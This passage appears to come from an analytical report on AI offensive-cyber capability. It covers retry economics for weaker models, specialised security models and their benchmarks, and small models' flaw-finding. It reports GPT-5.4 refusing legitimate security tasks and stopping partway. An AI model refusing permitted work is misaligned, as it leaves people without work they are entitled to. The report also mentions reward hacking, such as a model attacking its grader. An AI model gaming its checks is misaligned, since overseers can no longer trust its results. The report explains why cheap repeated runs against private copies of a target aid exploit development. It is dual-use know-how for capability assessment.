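If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

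1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to the 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs that cost as much as one Opus run. The success rates are hypothetical.

| Success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 71 runs | Average spending per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | $24 |
| 2% | 76% | $60 |
| 1% | 51% | $119 |
| 0.1% | 7% | $1,190 |
| 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Repeatedly running a model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts is a reasonable bet for $85, the price of a single Opus run, but the money is wasted if the model's success rate is zero. GLM-5.2 is too expensive for this approach, because $85 doesn't cover two runs.

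Testers usually can't tell which row of the table applies. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent has an 82 per cent chance of failing all ten runs in a typical AISI range test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that zero observed successes do not establish a success probability of zero. A tester would need 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success at a true rate of 2 per cent. Those runs would cost about $177 at list price with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so testers can easily afford enough runs for very cheap models.

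*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten. If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, nine attempts give it a 61 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by those closed models. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent, so the number of attempts K3 needs is very uncertain.

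Retries have closed a gap of this kind in tests of software repair. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 repair tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra on single attempts, but when both had four attempts, it solved 73.6 per cent of tasks at least once, against 72.8 per cent for Astra. DeepSeek had more to gain from retries because its results varied between attempts on 92 tasks, compared with 44 for Astra. The final difference is only two tasks, but it still shows that a single-attempt score can understate what a model can do with retries.

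### When retries can replace a stronger model

Repeated attempts by a weaker model can replace a stronger one only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, the operator can recognise a success, and failures have minor consequences. Exploit development often meets all three conditions. An attacker can run an exploit against a private copy of the target program and see at once whether it works, without anyone else noticing the failures.

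The security researcher Sean Heelan tested this kind of search in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, in January 2026. He asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, in six scenarios with different defences and objectives. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. A run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he was running in parallel.

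Heelan concludes that a state's offensive power may soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. His experiment supports this for exploit development against a modest target, QuickJS, which he notes is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Both models he used were near the frontier at the time. He thinks the search works only if the model can already interpret its results and choose sensible next steps, which a much weaker model may not be able to do.

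Recognising a success matters more as attempts multiply. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish producing a correct answer among many attempts from identifying it. An operator with a reliable checker can keep sampling until something works. Without one, a common method is to choose the most frequent answer, but if the model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to be chosen. Searching for flaws falls between these cases, because a crash or a working exploit confirms a suspected flaw, but a person may have to examine reports that come with neither.

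#### Attempts that fail together

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Bay and Yearick prove that when success rates vary, the formula gives an upper bound on the share of problems solved. An average success rate of 2 per cent might mean that a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time on one target in five and never on the rest. After 71 attempts per target, it would have broken into about 20 per cent of them, compared with the 76 per cent the formula predicts, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

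In the non-security data that Bay and Yearick examined, repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent. Most of the correlation came from differences between problems. If the same is true of attacks, the formula works fairly well for a single target whose success rate the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only an average from a benchmark could badly overestimate how much retries will help.

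#### Attempts that defenders notice

Failures have much more serious consequences for an attacker inside someone else's network. Heelan points out that the attacker cannot finish the search in private there, and that a wrong action can get them expelled and end the operation. The British National Cyber Security Centre, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so success rates measured there are weak evidence of how many attempts a real network would allow.

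Even a small risk of detection limits how much retrying can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and each failure has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29 per cent, however many attempts it makes. Criminals who will take any victim can avoid much of this limit by moving on to another organisation, but a state that needs to get into one particular ministry cannot.

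### What a country short of chips gains

A country with few advanced chips can use this route, but it is harder than list prices suggest. IAPS estimates that inference with Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as with Opus 4.6. At that price, a 100-million-token run would cost about $425. With six successes in every ten runs, each completed attack on "The Last Ones" would cost about $710. DeepSeek V4-Pro would match that cost per success if it completed the attack once in 600 runs.

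Even if DeepSeek matched Mythos Preview's cost per success, it would still use about 60 billion tokens per success, against fewer than 200 million for Mythos Preview. This may not matter to a buyer who rents the model from a foreign provider, but it would matter a great deal to a government that has to run it on its own chips, unless each DeepSeek token needed several hundred times less computation. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio of computation per token because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but DeepSeek's low price is poor evidence that the difference is that large.

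A country in this position can spread repeated attempts over older chips in different places and let them run for weeks, because separate runs don't have to communicate. But each copy of the model still has to fit in memory. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, or about eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many smaller machines can't replace such a cluster unless they can exchange data quickly.

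Such a country could probably run hundreds of private attempts to exploit one important program, but not the same number on every program it cares about. IAPS expects countries with plenty of compute to find flaws on demand in whatever software a target uses, instead of relying on a stockpile as they had to before. A country short of chips would have to choose its targets in advance, and a weaker model would use more of the country's limited compute on each one.

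## Cyber-specific training and specialised models

A follower can also make an existing model succeed more often by continuing its training on security work, without building a new base model. Several developers now offer a "cyber" model made this way, but they changed their models in quite different ways, some of which added little skill.

### Three ways to specialise a model

The simplest method is to continue training a model on security text, such as flaw reports, patches and accounts of past attacks. The model learns to predict the next token, much as it did in pre-training. This gives it knowledge but little practice. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that public accounts usually describe the steps that worked and leave out the earlier failures. To address this, they generated records of whole attacks and defences and trained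 a model on them.

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise security tasks. The developer puts a program with a known flaw in an isolated environment and asks the model to trigger the flaw. Software then checks whether the model's input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Security work suits this method because a computer can check many of the results. But if every attempt at a task fails, the developer has no success to reinforce.

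The third method is to relax a model's refusals for vetted users. Developers train general models to decline dangerous requests and often add separate filters to block them. Loosening either safeguard affects which requests get answered more than it affects the model's cyber skill.

Refusals and failed attempts are easy to confuse in a test because both score zero. Dahiya and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. A model that refuses half its tasks and solves half of the rest will score 25 per cent, and removing the refusals will double its score without making it more capable.

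### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in two stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the preview of 7 May as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not intend the preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the most permissive of three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, and vetted defenders had the same model with looser filters. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. With looser filters, it wrote one but refused to use it on a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live site and tested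 it on a local copy. Since the first two levels used the same model, the ordinary version also had the skill needed to write the exploit.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) makes a larger claim for the full version of 22 June, calling it both more permissive and more capable. It compares this version with GPT-5.5 on three tests. The third, SEC-bench Pro, measures long searches for flaws in complex software.

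| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | Refusals that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% of tasks |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% of tasks |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% of tasks |

The figures in the last column are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the two models are equally skilled and that GPT-5.5 scored lower only because it refused some tasks. The resulting pattern is plausible, since a cautious model would probably refuse to build exploits more often than to reproduce crashes. OpenAI does not say how often GPT-5.5 refused during these tests.

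The May preview makes refusals a less likely explanation. If GPT-5.5 had been refusing a third of ExploitGym's tasks, a version trained mainly to refuse less should have beaten it easily. But OpenAI said it did not expect the preview to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. The June version therefore probably gained some real skill, although OpenAI has not described the training that produced it. Scores for the preview on the same three tests would largely settle the matter by showing how much refusing less contributes by itself.

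### GLM-5.3 and the gains from post-training

The clearest public case of a follower improving an existing base model is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the IT company noze, quotes the launch post: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The model has the same 753-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. It uses about 40 billion of those parameters for each token, a common design that reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

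Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for both models. The last three tests in the table cover general software work.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% |
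| SWE-Marathon | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% |

The gain was much larger in exploit development (ExploitGym) than in reproducing crashes (CyberGym). CyberGym scores were already close to the maximum, but that explains only part of the difference. The odds of success rose about 1.6-fold on CyberGym and fourfold on ExploitGym with two hours per task.

On ExploitGym, further post-training improved GLM-5.2 far more than extra inference compute did. Extending the model's time from two hours to six added 10 solved tasks, while the further post-training added 76 within the original two hours. However, Z.ai had to pay for the training in advance and has not published its cost.

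These are Z.ai's own measurements, and the set-up may not have been identical for both models. The notes list Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work, as the scaffold for GLM-5.3 but do not specify the one used for GLM-5.2's cyber scores. A better scaffold could account for part of the gain. Four days after the launch, noze observed that CyberGym's public leaderboard did not yet list GLM-5.3. The coding gains have some outside support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

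ExploitBench scores also need careful interpretation because they include partial credit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, reaching an average of nearly nine of the sixteen graded capabilities per flaw, but Z.ai does not report how often it reached the last of these.

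#### How Z.ai trained it

Z.ai used the post-training recipe from GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of environments. In a typical coding task described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model received an engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training system had slowed down, repair it, and prove that the repair worked. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them.

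Each environment also needed a reliable way to judge the result. A separate grading agent checked that the task was solvable and then scored the model's attempt. Z.ai tested the graders and counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. The company also looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In security training, a poorly designed check could teach the model to attack the grader.

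On long tasks, some attempts also take far longer than others, so many chips sit idle if a developer waits for a whole batch to finish. Z.ai trained on each attempt as it finished, and split long attempts into shorter segments. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes using separate chips to generate attempts and to update the model, so that the two processes do not have to run in step. This may help a developer whose chips are of mixed quality, but the model still has to make just as many attempts.

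#### Whether the cyber skill was "emergent"

Z.ai's launch post said GLM-5.3 had "emergent cyber capabilities", which suggests that Z.ai had not trained the model for them. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

The two accounts mostly concern different skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws. The model got better at this as planned, but its ability to build exploits improved far more than Z.ai had intended. Axios is therefore right about discovery, and "emergent" is a fair word for the unexpected gain in exploit development, though not for the model's cyber skill as a whole. Z.ai's model card says only that cyber capability "developed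 faster than we expected", which is compatible with having trained for it.

GLM-5.3's gain in exploit development had some basis in its training. To prove that a flaw is real, a model often has to produce an input that triggers it, which is also the first step of an exploit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model improved by pursuing the rewards available for exploiting flaws, so some training tasks may have rewarded exploitation directly, whatever Z.ai intended. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence that attack skill can develop from ordinary coding work. It became much better at building exploits even though Moonshot had removed security material from the later stages of its training.

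General training may still have contributed a lot to GLM-5.3's gain in exploit development. The model's score also rose sixfold on Terminal Bench 3.0 and more than doubled on SWE-Marathon, so exploit development was not the only difficult skill that improved sharply. Z.ai has not published a version trained without the security tasks, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from those tasks and how much from general training.

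#### A comparison with Kimi K3

Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 provides an indirect check, because the two models have about the same general ability. Both score 60 on Artificial Analysis' index of general performance. Their coding scores are also close, at 88.2 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 88.3 for K3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, and 66.9 and 67.5 on DeepSWE. If general ability determined cyber skill, they should be about equally good at building exploits.

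With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks and K3 solved 36. Part of this difference comes from how Z.ai measured time. It converted each model's output into hours at the model's usual speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so two hours allowed GLM-5.3 up to 828,000 tokens and K3 up to 288,000.

K3's six-hour result gives a fairer comparison because, at K3's speed, six hours allows 864,000 tokens, slightly more than GLM-5.3 had. K3 solved 70 tasks in that time, while GLM-5.3 solved 105. Comparing the models at similar token counts therefore cuts the gap from 69 tasks to 35.

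The remaining gap is the best evidence in Z.ai's results that cyber-specific training matters. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, but its larger size did not make up for whatever it lacked. But the two models differ in many other ways, and K3's general scores may overstate its general ability if distillation raised them. Security training probably contributed to the gap, but this comparison can't show how much.

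Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 real software flaws, according to Axios, but this count is weak evidence of what the models can do. When noze examined the public register, it found 2,436 entries, of which 2,383 were still secret to give software makers time to repair the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet check them. One security company had submitted 56 per cent of the total, and university laboratories had submitted many of the others, so people at those organisations may have contributed a great deal to the findings.

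### Smaller and cheaper security models

GLM-5.3 is a large model. Microsoft and Google have specialised models that cost less to run, and have reported CyberGym scores above those of much larger general models. A larger model helped produce Microsoft's score.

#### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on 27 July 2026. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the model has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them for each token. GLM-5.3 uses eight times as many per token. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works inside MDASH, an agent system that uses several models to find, check and repair flaws.

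Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash from a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. It trained that model further on code to make MAI-Code-1-Flash, then added training on security tasks. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists tasks in preparing software for analysis, scanning it for flaws, demonstrating the flaws and repairing them, with reinforcement learning in environments where the model could run real programs. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) dates the coding model's release to 2 June, so the security version followed within two months. The training data for the whole series still runs to more than 10 trillion tokens.

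Microsoft reports a score of 95.95 per cent on CyberGym for MDASH, a system that combines MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with the much larger GPT-5.4. The other four models in the chart score between 83.2 and 85.6 per cent. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the small model can handle up to 90 per cent of the tasks and that GPT-5.4 takes the exceptionally hard ones. In Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), Microsoft's head of AI security put the small model's share at roughly 95 per cent of the work. On either figure, the remaining tasks may determine the score.

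The scoring method matters as well. In August, Suleyman and Gallot published three results for the same system:

| What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program, through any flaw | 96% |
| At least one of the submitted inputs triggers the intended flaw | 90.4% |
| The single input chosen as the final answer triggers the intended flaw | 86.3% |

The strictest method cuts the system's lead over the best rival in the chart to less than a point. It would also be the natural way to compare a system that submits many candidates with a model that submits one.

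Microsoft reports that MDASH scored 88.4 per cent before MAI-Cyber-1-Flash replaced 80 per cent of its models. Comparing this with the later score is almost a before-and-after test of the small model, but the model card does not state which scoring method produced the earlier figure. If it was the second method, the gain falls from about 7.5 points to 2. Suleyman and Gallot's claim about cost is more modest and easier to accept. They say the new combination costs half as much as the best earlier one, which used three OpenAI models.

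Microsoft also tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone, in a simple scaffold. It scored 31.4 per cent on CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym. The zeros suggest that a small model can help find and repair flaws without being able to build serious exploits. But Microsoft had trained the model not to carry out offensive tasks, and its safeguards were deliberately cautious, so some of those failures may have been refusals. Microsoft does not give the refusal rate. It also does not give the coding model's scores on the same tests, which would show what the security training added.

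#### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is part of Google's fast, low-cost Flash series. Google does not publish the model's size. SiliconANGLE reports that the model scored 86.2 per cent on CyberGym, against 83.8 for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes the previous security model as a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash fine-tuned to find and repair flaws. In the newer pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber, the general model received security training as well. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the coding and reasoning gains in the models' shared core partly to rigorous cybersecurity training. The general model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, so Google, like Z.ai, was improving an existing model.

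If Google is right, security training can improve general ability, just as general training can improve security ability. A developer might then have a commercial reason to keep security tasks in its training even if it did not want to sell a security product.

The "Cyber" version shares its core with the general Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is hard to know what the specialised version adds. Google gives it looser safeguards and restricts it to vetted organisations, but does not say how much further training it received. The announcement has no CyberGym score for the general model with its safeguards removed, so the Cyber version's advantage could come from greater skill, looser safeguards or both.

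It is also unclear whether the comparison with larger models was fair. Google ran the previous model inside CodeMender, its own scaffold for security work. CodeMender could call the model up to five times for one final report, while the competing scores came from the rivals' own publications (Google DeepMind, 2026). The result therefore measures the model and CodeMender together, though five calls to a cheap model may still be a sensible use of money. Google does not say whether the newer model had the same help.

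Google prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them, and the model's other results reflect this. On CWE-bench, the model repaired 47.2 per cent of flaws at the first attempt, while a leading frontier model repaired 47.8 per cent at a much higher price. Google's Chrome security team found that Google's model produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. The announcement includes no score for exploit development, so a strong result on CyberGym is not evidence that the model could replace Mythos Preview in an attack.

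#### How the specialised models compare

The four models score almost equally on CyberGym if Microsoft's strictest figure is used for its system, but their known results in exploit development differ widely.

| Model | Parameters (total; used per token) | CyberGym | Set-up for CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not published | 85.6% | One model; budget not stated | 39.5% |
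| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion; 40 billion | 84.5% | Claude Code; one attempt, no time limit | 12.1% in two hours |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 137 billion; 5 billion | 86.3% | MDASH, together with GPT-5.4 | 0, working alone |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Not published | 86.2% | Scaffold and number of calls not stated | Not reported |

The four developers used different scaffolds and budgets, so a difference of one or two points on CyberGym is too small to rank their models. The ExploitGym figures are not strictly comparable either. In Z.ai's two-hour test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9 per cent of the tasks, less than the 25.95 per cent OpenAI reports for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI probably allowed more time or counted successes differently.

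### The argument for "vertical" security models

Dahiya and colleagues argue that security needs "vertical" models, models built for one field, and that specialisation matters more than scale. They compared two of their own, one for defence and one for attack, with six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both are versions of an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, trained further on tens of thousands of records of attacks and defences.

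In the first experiment, each model read 150 short pieces of C, Java and Python code and judged whether each was vulnerable. Seventy-eight of the pieces contained a flaw.

| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised defence model | 66 | 7 | 87.3% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 78.0% |
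| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning off) | 58 | 24 | 70.7% |

The specialised model raised the fewest false alarms but missed more flaws than four of the general models. Its developers had trained it to call code safe when in doubt, so this result partly reflects a choice about caution. That choice suits a company with few people to check reports. The model's lead over Codex 5.3 is six judgements out of 150, which may be chance. The specialised model also used far fewer tokens, averaging 218 per judgement, against 572 for Codex and 3,961 for Sonnet.

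The second experiment is larger than the first but supports the paper's argument less. The researchers built five web applications with 118 known flaws and had models attack them without seeing the code. The main results come from running Claude Code, which uses a general model, with four kinds of support.

| Support given to the model | Flaws found (of 118) |
|---|---|
| A plain instruction to look for flaws | 17 |
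| The same, with professional security tools | 36 |
| Tools and a separate step-by-step method for each type of flaw | 83 |
| A fixed procedure in which ordinary software confirms each flaw | 68 |

The method more than doubled the number of flaws found with tools alone, using a general model throughout. Dahiya and colleagues report that their specialised attack model reached similar totals in the fixed procedure. These results are good evidence that expert methods and organised agents help, but they suggest that a specialised model was not necessary. The underlying model still mattered, because Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws with the same step-by-step method. The attack model's clearest advantage was that it did not refuse, whereas GPT-5.4 kept stopping partway through.

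The paper's summary also makes the general models look weaker than its full results do. According to the summary, they found 4 to 8 per cent of the flaws unaided and 10 to 19 per cent with tools. Across all five applications, Claude Code found 14 per cent unaided and 31 per cent with tools. The summary's figures match only the results for the first two applications.

The study's design makes the value of specialisation hard to judge. The paper does not report scores for the original 80-billion-parameter model, so readers cannot tell how much the training improved it. The training data also included records generated from the benchmark's own applications, which could have taught the attack model about the flaws it later had to find.

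The authors have an interest in the outcome too. They use a super-intel.ai address, and both specialised models carry the SuperIntel name. The paper says it is an advantage that customers can run the attack model on their own hardware, but does not say whether the models are for sale.

### What specialisation can replace

Specialisation can save a follower from training a new base model. Z.ai more than tripled its two-hour ExploitGym result using a base model it already had. Skipping pre-training partly offsets a shortage of advanced chips. A follower with no base model of its own can start from someone else's open weights, as Dahiya and colleagues did.

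A model must already solve some tasks to learn from practice. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, so a developer training it on tasks of that difficulty would need roughly 30 attempts for each success. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need over 30 times as much computation for each example worth reinforcing, and one that never succeeds would produce no examples to reinforce.

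A developer can ease this problem by starting with simpler tasks or by rewarding partial progress, such as a crash or a leaked memory address. It can also train the weaker model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, if it has access to them. These methods lower the ability a starting model needs, but no published result shows by how much. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's scores of zero on ExploitGym are consistent with the idea that a small model needs more than security training, but they are weak evidence because the model also refused tasks.

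Post-training also uses a lot of computation. In exploit development, each practice attempt can run for hours, and the developer has to run the target software and the graders as well. Z.ai has not published how much computing it used, so GLM-5.3 shows only that a Chinese developer had the resources for specialisation in 2026, not that specialisation takes little computing. A country with a few hundred chips might manage to train a model to imitate tens of thousands of recorded examples, but not to run reinforcement learning on a model of GLM-5.3's size.

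Specialised training also depends on expertise, because someone has to collect software flaws, build environments where those flaws can be exploited, and write checks that the model cannot cheat. Suleyman and Gallot consider Microsoft's decades of security records its deepest advantage. An established security company such as 360 might also have much of this material, even if it has fewer chips than a frontier developer. That would make specialisation more attractive to it than to a new entrant.

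Cyber-specific training tends to improve models on the tasks it covers, although GLM-5.3's skill with exploits shows that the gains can spread to related tasks. None of the four developers' announcements includes a result on a simulated network, so it is unknown whether specialisation helps a model carry out a complete intrusion. Practice on isolated flaws may do little to improve the planning and error recovery that a long intrusion requires.

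The leaders can also specialise, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and Google made security training part of a general model. Specialisation helps a follower narrow the gap only while it does more of this training than the leaders, or does it better. In Z.ai's own two-hour ExploitGym test, GPT-5.6 Sol still solved about twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3.

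## Can small models find the same flaws?

Some critics argue that Anthropic exaggerated, because small models can already find the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, even without special security training. Their main evidence is a test by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. AISLE published the test within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026.

### AISLE's test

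In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort describes testing models on two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. One is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. A function copies a credential from the network into a space with 96 bytes left without checking its length, like the library kiosk that didn't check the length of a name. The other, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is subtler. It depends on numbers that wrap round after reaching their maximum, like a car's odometer, so two comparisons that should contradict each other can both be true.

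AISLE showed each model only the flawed function and some context. The models answered a single prompt and had no tools. For OpenBSD, the prompt also included a strong hint to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round.

| Model | Parameters (total; used per token) | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion; 5.1 billion | Recognised | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
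| Kimi K2 | Not stated | Recognised | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion; all | Recognised | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion; 37 billion | Recognised | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not stated | Recognised | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion; 3.6 billion | Recognised | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Not stated | Recognised | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion; all | Recognised | F | 2 of 3 |

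All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole OpenBSD flaw, while Qwen3 32B labelled the flawed code robust. Fort calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that performance does not rise steadily with size and the best model changes from task to task.

The last column comes from a follow-up test, which AISLE ran after a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had repaired the function. AISLE ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

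These errors make the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive, since a model that called all code vulnerable would also have flagged the flaw every time. Repaired code is a hard test because it looks almost the same as the flawed version, so the models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. GPT-OSS-120b is the best evidence for AISLE's argument, because it was right about both versions of the FreeBSD function and also explained the harder OpenBSD flaw.

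### Finding a flaw in a whole codebase

The main objection to AISLE's test is that recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. FreeBSD's kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, and AISLE had already picked out the right function.

Semgrep, which sells code scanners, measured how much this help matters. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models either the whole file or just the faulty function, and ran each model eight times. With the whole FreeBSD file, the models named the flaw as their main finding in only 2 of 40 runs. With the function alone, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it in all 24 runs. With the whole OpenBSD file, the five models produced one partly correct main finding in 40 runs.

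These results are a serious problem for AISLE's original test, but they don't show that small models are worse than large ones, because the frontier models also struggled with whole files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission), overstates the models' failures. It claims that they mostly failed even when Semgrep selected the function, which is wrong for the FreeBSD flaw.

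The set-up can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but reproduced it in all three runs by Vidoc Security, another security company, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. GPT-5.4 missed it every time in Vidoc's test. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc reports that both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, for less than $30 per file. They only partly reproduced two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement.

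#### AISLE's reply

Fort answers that a scaffold can do the selecting. Anthropic's own scaffold also narrows the search by ranking files before Mythos Preview examines them. AISLE's simpler scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*, gives a cheap model every file in turn. The model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters, then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Several rounds of sceptical review follow, in which the model can search the rest of the code for evidence.

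AISLE tried this scanner with six models on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function all three times before, was now right every time. One reason may be that the scanner could look up a definition in another file which shows that the length can't be negative. Many of the earlier false alarms wrongly assumed that it could. The test counted only alarms about this one flaw, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the models raised about the rest of the file.

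AISLE then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review, and AISLE's staff used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. AISLE spent less than $100 on model fees for all the scanning and testing in the post.

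This answers the objection better than the original test did, because nobody told the model where to look. However, Fort doesn't say which models powered the coding assistants, so a stronger model may have done the final sorting. He also doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again, and he expects it to miss many of the complex flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

### The base-rate problem

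Scanning every file can also produce far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly all code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the flaws but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound functions. It will raise 9 true alarms and 999 false ones (10 per cent of 9,990), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes an hour to check, one reviewer will need about six months of full-time work to check them all.

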